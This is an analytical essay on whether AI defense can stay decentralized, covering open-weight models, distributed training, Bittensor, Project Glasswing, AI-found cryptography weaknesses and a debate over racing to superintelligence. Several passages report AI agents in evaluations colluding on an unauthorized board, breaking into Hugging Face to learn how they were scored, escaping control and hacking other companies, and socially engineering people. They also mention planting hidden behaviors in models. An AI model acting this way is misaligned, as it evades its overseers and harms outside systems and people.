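A model's parameters have to fit in memory. A model with N billion parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up N × b/8 gigabytes. Developers usually release parameters at 8 or 16 bits, and users can round them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality.

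| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A good gaming computer |
| 952 billion | 1,904 GB | 476 GB | A server with eight data-center chips |

*Four weeks of open weights* (2026) surveys fifteen releases from that summer. One is a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.9 GB, or about 1.2 bits per parameter, that runs on a laptop. The largest has 952 billion parameters. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

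About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the open models that trail closed ones by only a few months are usually much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters. Most of these models are too large for all but a few people to run at home, so everyone else rents them from a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A host can read its customers' requests and refuse them. But it has less power over them than Infura has over a MetaMask user who never opens the settings, because most of its customers are developers and rival hosts offer the same models.

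Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, but training one takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, a very large collection of text, and engineers who have done it before. The developer has to pay for all of this before the first user arrives. This is the same kind of fixed cost as in the economic models of blockchain mining, but far larger. Unlike BitTorrent users, who share the work of uploading, a model's users don't share the work of training it.

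Users who adapt a model also inherit choices they can't inspect. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was put together. Without that, outsiders can't retrain the model or easily rule out that someone planted a hidden behavior in it. A Swiss public consortium has released a model with its weights, data and code, so full disclosure is possible, but the most popular developers don't do it.

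The high HHI for downloads therefore means something different from a high HHI for staking. Alibaba can't remotely switch off or change a downloaded copy of Qwen, but it decides what the next version will be like and whether to publish it. If Alibaba stopped publishing, people could keep using the old models, which would fall further behind each month. Those models may be good enough for translation for years, but a tool that looks for security flaws loses value as soon as attackers have a better one.

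### Hugging Face and the July break-in

Lambert and Brand call Hugging Face the primary destination for open models. Programs often download a model from it by name, and they get the current version unless the programmer has specified another. Someone who could alter a popular file might therefore reach thousands of systems within hours.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. In August, METR, an organization that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents weren't trying to poison the world's supply of models, but an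 attacker with that goal would also choose Hugging Face.

Hugging Face is easier to do without than most shared services in the web's history. Models already on users' disks keep working if it goes offline. Other sites, such as ModelScope in China, carry many of the same files, and the French company Mistral released a model in 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link. Users can also compare a file's hash with one the developer published elsewhere. These options protect people who prepare for trouble, but a company whose software automatically fetches the latest version would have no warning of a problem.

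### Training over the internet

If many small contributors could train a model together, making models could become as dispersed as running them. The obstacle is the amount of data they would have to exchange. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some text, calculate how every parameter should change, and average their results before the next step. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 144 GB. Sending that takes moments inside a data center but would take more than three hours over a connection that uploads 100 megabits per second, and training needs many thousands of steps.

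Researchers at Google DeepMind described the usual way around this in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each of k participants starts from the same parameters θ and trains alone for many steps, 500 in the original experiments, to reach its own version θᵢ. Only then do the participants combine their results:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k, and the new θ is θ − ηΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. (The real method also carries over some of the previous change.) Later versions compress what each participant sends more than a hundredfold, which would cut the three hours to under two minutes.

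The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text, using machines in several countries. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is a good estimate of the computation used in training.

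| Model | Estimated operations | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | About 40 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the last two figures because the companies don't publish them. An eightfold increase in a little over a year is fast, but two runs are too few to establish a trend, and closed training also grew in the same period.

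Even in these runs, a small group made the decisions while the work was spread over many owners' computers, a pattern that Bodó and colleagues found in distributed networks generally. Prime Intellect chose INTELLECT-1's design and data and coordinated the companies that lent machines. Covenant-72B let anyone join, but each participant needed a server with eight of Nvidia's data-center chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars, and only about twenty took part at a time. One team designed its model, wrote the software and decided when to stop training. Participants exchanged results through storage rented from Cloudflare.

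### Bittensor's stake and rewards

Covenant-72B's participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work in its own token, TAO. Bittensor consists of many "subnets", each a competition at one task, such as training a model or answering questions. Miners do the task and validators score their work. By rule, 41 percent of a subnet's rewards go to miners, 41 percent to validators and those who stake with them, and 18 percent to the subnet's owner.

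The software weights each validator's scores by its stake and lowers any score that lacks support from validators holding at least half of the stake. This stops a small validator from inventing a high score for a friend. It also lets validators with most of the stake decide which miners get paid.

In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Lui and Sun examined ledger data from all 64 subnets active at the time. They found that stake and rewards were both considerably concentrated, and that rewards depended overwhelmingly on stake and much less on the quality of the work. They propose capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile, which would raise the number of wallets needed for a majority. As with Sui's cap, large holders could get around it by splitting their stake across wallets. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs a competing network, but others can check their figures against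 the public ledger.

An emergency in July 2024 is better evidence of who controlled Bittensor. Thieves put malicious code in a copy of its software on a public download site and used it to steal about $8 million in TAO. The Opentensor Foundation, whose machines wrote all the blocks at the time, stopped the network from processing transactions. This probably saved users money, and it showed that a small group could halt Bittensor.

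### Glasswing's flaws and their fixes

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, uses AI to find flaws in widely used software before attackers do. Anthropic first gave its strongest model for this work to selected organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because the same model could help attackers. Anthropic and its partners therefore choose which software to check. They report flaws privately to the software's maintainers, which is normal practice in computer security, and publish details later.

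Maintainers have to fix the flaws that Anthropic reports to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed.

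That percentage may make the project look worse than it is. Many reports were probably recent, some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and a minor flaw can reasonably wait. Half a year is too short to know whether the backlog will shrink. But the backlog has a plausible cause that is unlikely to go away by itself. A model can examine code around the clock, while a volunteer has to read each report, confirm the flaw and make sure the repair breaks nothing else. A published repair also protects only those who install it, and many operators are slow to do so, as Bitcoin's were.

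Glasswing spreads the benefits of defense widely, because anyone who uses the repaired software is safer. But the ability to find the flaws stays with Anthropic and those it admits. Open-weight models could give maintainers the same ability without needing Anthropic's permission, six or seven months later by Barry's estimate, but attackers would get it at the same time.

### The call for new cryptography

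On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA said the discoveries don't pose an immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Post-quantum methods are designed to resist future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, so the newly found weaknesses don't affect them.

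Three days later, a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately come across the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The two companies are withholding their methods and have not named the affected systems.

A good argument for secrecy here is that defenders need years to replace cryptography, while an attacker who knew the method might need much less time to use it. According to Associated Press' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

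*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how NIST's silence leaves administrators unsure which systems to replace first, so they rely on hints from people who may or may not have been briefed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was broken, in the specialists' sense of the word. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and he fears a rushed migration that takes important systems down. He would rather have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government than the NSA, which also breaks codes and so has reasons to keep weaknesses secret.

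The government may also have tried to control the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause work on breaking encryption, that it is unclear whether all of them did, and that the NSA has sometimes slowed unreleased models. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency proposed a "first look" at future findings. The NSA disputes that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so the extent of its control is unsettled. In both versions, two companies and a few officials decide what the public learns. The accounts conflict and are only days old, so it is too early to treat this as the pattern for later discoveries.

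Unlike the discovery, the defense is open to everyone, because NIST has published the new standards and anyone may write software that follows them. But large companies again have the advantage in installing it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several older methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare can upgrade the connections between millions of websites and their visitors at once, as Google did for the domains whose mail it receives.

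Blockchains have no equivalent of Cloudflare for this. Bitcoin and Ethereum use 256-bit elliptic curves to prove who may spend a coin. If Valsorda's inference is right and extends to the curve they use, their developers would have to agree on a new kind of signature, nearly everyone would have to install it, and each owner who holds their own keys would then have to move their coins. Owners who have lost their keys or stopped paying attention wouldn't move theirs, and an attacker might eventually take those coins.

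## What the record implies for decentralized AI defense

Critics of d/acc can argue from this history that decentralized AI defense will concentrate too, because open networks have tended to concentrate and AI defense has the same causes of concentration. People who build it to avoid a central power would then end up with one anyway.

The claim that open networks become concentrated is mostly right. Mining, staking, token voting, email and web hosting all came to depend heavily on a few large operators. BitTorrent is an exception, and protocols that never attracted many users are not evidence either way. A new open network will therefore probably become concentrated, but not necessarily. Concentration defeats the purpose of d/acc only if large operators can use it against people who object, and the argument doesn't show that they can. Three exchanges did use their power this way when they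 voted with their customers' tokens to hand Steem to a new owner. But GHash.io soon lost its majority of Bitcoin mining.

The claim that AI defense has the same causes is true of some defensive technologies and false of others.

### Five questions about a defensive technology

Past cases suggest that a technology is more likely to become concentrated if it stops working without continuous service from someone else, as MetaMask did without Infura, or if supplying it involves large fixed costs. Concentration is also more likely if users gain when others choose the same supplier, as owners of a staking token do, or if the technology relies on a shared reputation system or threat list, like the blocklists that mail servers use. If users can easily leave, a large operator can do less with its position.

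The answers below are an analysis by analogy with the earlier cases, not measurements.

| Technology | Outside service? | Large fixed costs? | Gains from more users? | Shared reputation or threat list? | Cheap exit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filter | No | Only for materials | No | No | Yes | Likely to stay dispersed |
| Formally verified program | No | For writing the proof | Slight | No | Yes | Few makers with little power over users |
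| Locally run open-weight model | Only for new versions | Very large, for training | Some | No | Yes, while several companies publish | Dispersed use, concentrated supply |
| Shared threat-detection service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with preparation | Likely to concentrate |
| Token-governed AI network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, validators' scores | Partly | Likely to concentrate |

An air filter needs electricity and an occasional replacement part. During the Covid pandemic, many schools made their own by taping furnace filters to box fans. Filters also protect people who don't own one, since fewer infections in one building mean fewer elsewhere. This benefit doesn't depend on the brand, so it gives the largest maker no advantage. The supply of materials is the weak point. In early 2020, mask makers ran short of melt-blown polypropylene, a fabric that many air filters also use. A shortage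 stops people from getting new filters, but installed ones keep working. The pocket air testers in Buterin's scene set in 2042 are less independent, because they need a software update for each new virus.

A formally verified program comes with a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that the program meets its specification. Writing the proof can take a lot of work. The team behind seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, spent roughly 20 person-years on it. AI that writes proofs should reduce that work, but a few groups may still produce most of the proofs. Those groups would have little power over users, who can check the proofs themselves and keep the programs for as long as they like. But a proof doesn't protect users from a mistake in the specification. If a million machines run the same program, they all have the same mistake, and most of their owners will depend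 on someone else to correct it.

An open-weight model on its owner's computer is just as hard to take away, but it goes out of date. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, an open model six months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. If its developer stopped publishing new models, after a year the same copy would be eighteen months behind and could handle tasks only about a tenth as long, assuming the trend continued and applied to security work. Its owner could switch models only if another company was still publishing good ones.

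### Why threat detection favors size

A shared threat-detection service collects reports of attacks from its members and warns the others. How much members gain from its size depends on the type of attack. Suppose an attack hits m organizations one after another, in random order. A service covers a share s of all organizations and warns its members as soon as one of them is hit. A member who is among the victims gets a warning unless every earlier victim was outside the service. The chance of a warning is

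1 − [1 − (1 − s)ᵐ] / (ms).

| Organizations attacked | Chance of a warning if the service covers 10 percent | Chance of a warning if it covers 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 80 percent |

A medium-sized defense service protects its members from a mass attack almost as well as a huge one, so several could coexist, just as small mining pools serve miners nearly as well as large ones. But a larger service is far better against an attack on ten chosen targets. AI makes it easier to tailor attacks to their victims, which may push defenders toward the largest service. A specialized service could avoid some of this pressure. If attackers are targeting hospitals, a service that covers half of all hospitals is as useful to its members as one that covers half of all potential targets.

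Competing services could also exchange warnings, so that all of them benefit from their combined size, as email providers do by sharing a mail protocol. But someone would still have to decide which warnings to believe, and a false warning could cut off an honest organization, just as blocklists cut off new mail servers.

A token-governed AI network has these problems, and its votes can also be bought. On Bittensor, for example, the largest stakers can decide which miners get paid. People who only send requests to such a network can easily go elsewhere, but token holders leave by selling their votes. If a small holder sells to a large one, control becomes more concentrated, whereas a miner who leaves a mining pool reduces the computing power its operator controls.

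The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against services than against things that people can keep and use on their own. Much of d/acc consists of such things, including filters and hardened software, but the defenses that most need AI, such as spotting a new attack within minutes, tend to be services. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin writes that choosing good directions for technology takes "active human intention", because the pursuit of profit won't find them automatically. One way to apply that intention is to run less of each defense as a service. For example, if a detector runs on its owner's computer and can take its threat list from any of several publishers, each publisher has less power than a company that routes all its customers' traffic through its own machines.

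### Alexander's fallback plan

Buterin's most recent defense of dispersal came out of a dispute over whether safety-minded people should help build the most powerful AI. *Against SURA*, by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposes a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, AI companies that take the dangers seriously must stop work even if they expect their rivals to continue. Their worried employees, including those who work on safety, should quit. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to carry on. Alexander objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

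Alexander's first choice is a pause that all companies and governments agree to, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. He restated both in a reply to Buterin, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. If there is no worldwide pause, he wants to keep what he calls Plan C available. *Contra Scott on SURA* summarizes it in four steps. First, safety-minded companies widen their lead over the others. Second, they pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. Third, they work on making one AI as safe as possible. Fourth, they release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

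According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that a worldwide pause is unlikely and that much of the chance of a good outcome therefore lies in this fallback. He argues that if careful people all quit, less careful ones will lead. He makes a similar argument about war and disarmament. He wants countries to do everything they can to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

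Mowshowitz disagrees with much of Alexander's post but agrees with it about how unlikely a pause is, which he considers its strongest point. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) adds an economic reason to want a leader. Monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it is ahead of its rivals and has some market power. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, but he says his views are independent of the company.) In the mining models, competition similarly reduces the margin that covers everything else. Decker's argument establishes that a leader could afford monitoring and delays, but it doesn't establish that the leader would choose to spend money on them.

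Other critics reject the choice between racing and giving up. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its capability research, have its staff work on alignment and products while it sees whether others follow, and resume training if they don't. Pace answers Alexander's analogies with his own, in which a drug cartel arms itself to overthrow the Mexican government and a militia plans to seize power first and hand it back later. He asks whether the government should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

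### Buterin's case against one leader

Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA* on 28 November 2026 and claims only medium confidence in it. Alexander had earlier distinguished "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for whoever is right, from violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin says Plan C goes against the ideal of favoring asymmetric weapons. Its reasoning is that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get to powerful AI first, and any group can say that about itself. He quotes a podcast about Bitcoin's block size dispute, which produced SegWit2x, that describes the conflict as two good ideals colliding. If most conflicts are like that, feeling certain of being right is weak grounds for overriding the other side.

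He also has practical objections. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he considers it uncertain whether anyone can align such a system, whether its abilities can be separated from its safety, and whether the leader can keep control during a race, all of which the plan assumes. If several companies follow the plan, each may see the others' speed as a threat. Other countries would also depend on the winner, and Buterin says the laboratories' proposals for sharing the gains focus on their own countries' citizens and give everyone else no enforceable claim.

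Alexander accepts that safety-minded companies may fail to agree on a pause. He and Buterin differ mainly over what to do if that happens, and Buterin's answer depends on how good his alternative is. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists four parts of that alternative: open model weights, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

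Open weights reduce a leader's advantage as long as someone keeps releasing strong models. Buterin sympathizes with the Chinese and other laboratories that release them, but there are few such laboratories, and any of them could stop. Distributed defenses will stay distributed if people can run them on their own, but probably won't if they are sold as a subscription. Cryptographic checks let users verify an answer without trusting the company that supplied it, though the slow spread of light clients suggests that people may not use these checks much. Anyone who builds the checks now would have to use the new post-quantum methods because of the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December.

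Cross-border oversight differs from the other parts because it keeps a center and divides control over it. Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights among several jurisdictions. If five jurisdictions each held a different fifth, all five would have to cooperate to run the model, so no four could misuse it, but any one could switch it off. If they kept spare copies so that any four could run the model, it would take two to switch it off, but four could misuse it. Tor's directory servers divide control in a similar way. Splitting the weights also wouldn't stop whoever trained the model from keeping a copy, since they normally have all the weights before the split.

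### Partial dispersal and hidden dependence

Defenders of d/acc can accept that their networks will concentrate and still prefer them to a single controller. Suppose any company offering a service has a 10 percent chance of refusing a lawful user. If three companies offer it and decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.1 percent. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) goes further, calling concentrated power the greatest risk from AI, and sees no natural monopoly in the most advanced models. The frequent changes of leader among open models give his view on monopoly some support, although downloads have stayed concentrated.

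However, companies under the same laws rarely decide independently. After the 2023 court ruling on Tornado Cash, the builders of most Ethereum blocks dropped its transactions within weeks. The builder Titan didn't, and the payments continued. Even this weak form of dispersal made a difference, because if one builder had made every block and obeyed the ruling, it could have stopped the payments.

Critics can reply that hidden dependence is worse than open authority, because people can prepare for an authority's failure, appeal its decisions or vote out its managers only if they know they depend on it. A hospital that runs an "open" threat detector may not know that every copy gets its threat list from one company. Even sincere support for openness can hide such a dependence. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto that rejected the idea that extreme concentration of power is the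 only safe path for AI. In a Techdirt post, Mike Masnick agreed with him about open AI but called him the last person to trust to deliver it.

This is a good reason to inspect decentralized systems, as Marlinspike did when his NFT disappeared. It is a weaker reason to prefer a central one, because an inspector can find a hidden dependence and engineers can often add an alternative. The central authorities in AI aren't very open either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave only a partial account, and not until the end of July. In August the public learned that the situation was much worse than the company's first announcements had implied.

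### Whether users can leave in time

Operators who can lose their users have a reason to treat them well. Solana's delegators leave validators that raise their commissions, and Ethereum's validators moved to relays that were faster and didn't filter transactions. This supports d/acc even where a network has concentrated, because a large operator is less dangerous when it fears losing its users.

The threat of leaving works slowly, though, and some attacks are fast. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. A miner can switch pools within minutes of noticing a problem, but the owner of a website behind Cloudflare couldn't log in to leave during the November 2025 outage. If a threat-detection service fails during an attack, its members will learn only after the damage is done that they should have left.

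The risk of losing users also deters an operator only if it expects to need them later. A company that thought it was months away from a decisive lead in AI might not care whether its customers left. Mining pools and staking services had no prospect of a comparable gain, so their restraint is weak evidence that such a company would show restraint too.

Defenders can prepare by running two detectors with separately written software and separate lists, or by keeping a local model that works without a connection. Ethereum's maintainers encourage a mix of software for the same reason. A backup costs money every year but helps only in an emergency, so many organizations won't have one.

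### Central failures and wider access for attackers

Closed laboratories have also failed to keep control of their AI systems, which is what their defenders want to trust them to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI evaluation, and Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a similar incident at Anthropic in which AI agents used social engineering on people. A plan that relies on one careful company must allow for the chance that the company loses control of its own system.

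These incidents don't show that wider access would be safer. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that the danger is a reason for nobody to build superintelligence. An open-weight developer could make the same mistakes and couldn't recall the model after noticing them.

Dispersing control among more operators also makes a harm less likely if it requires all of them to cooperate, as censorship usually does, but more likely if any one of them can do it alone. If a thousand people have a model capable of helping with a devastating attack, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of trying one, the chance that at least one tries is 63 percent. Attackers would also need materials and skill, but the risk still rises with the number of people who have access.

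Mowshowitz, discussing the December announcements on cryptography in *AI #197* (2026), warns that AI will gain abilities nobody had thought to look for, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. In this case, the lead gave two companies time to warn the government before publishing anything. But Naam argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access, since a water utility can't defend itself with a tool it isn't allowed to use.

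Both arguments depend on how defenders use the time before open models catch up. Barry estimates that open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by about as long as Project Glasswing had been running when VulnCheck counted how many of its reported flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck found few. If that count is roughly right and the pace of fixes doesn't improve, attackers with open models would find most of the same flaws still there. A longer lead would help only if maintainers had enough staff to use the extra time for fixes.

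Air filters largely avoid this conflict because they are of almost no use to an attacker. Verified programs mostly avoid it too, although criminals can also use secure software. For AI models, a possible compromise is staged release, in which defenders get a model some months before its weights become public. Someone then has to decide who counts as a defender, and in Glasswing Anthropic decides.
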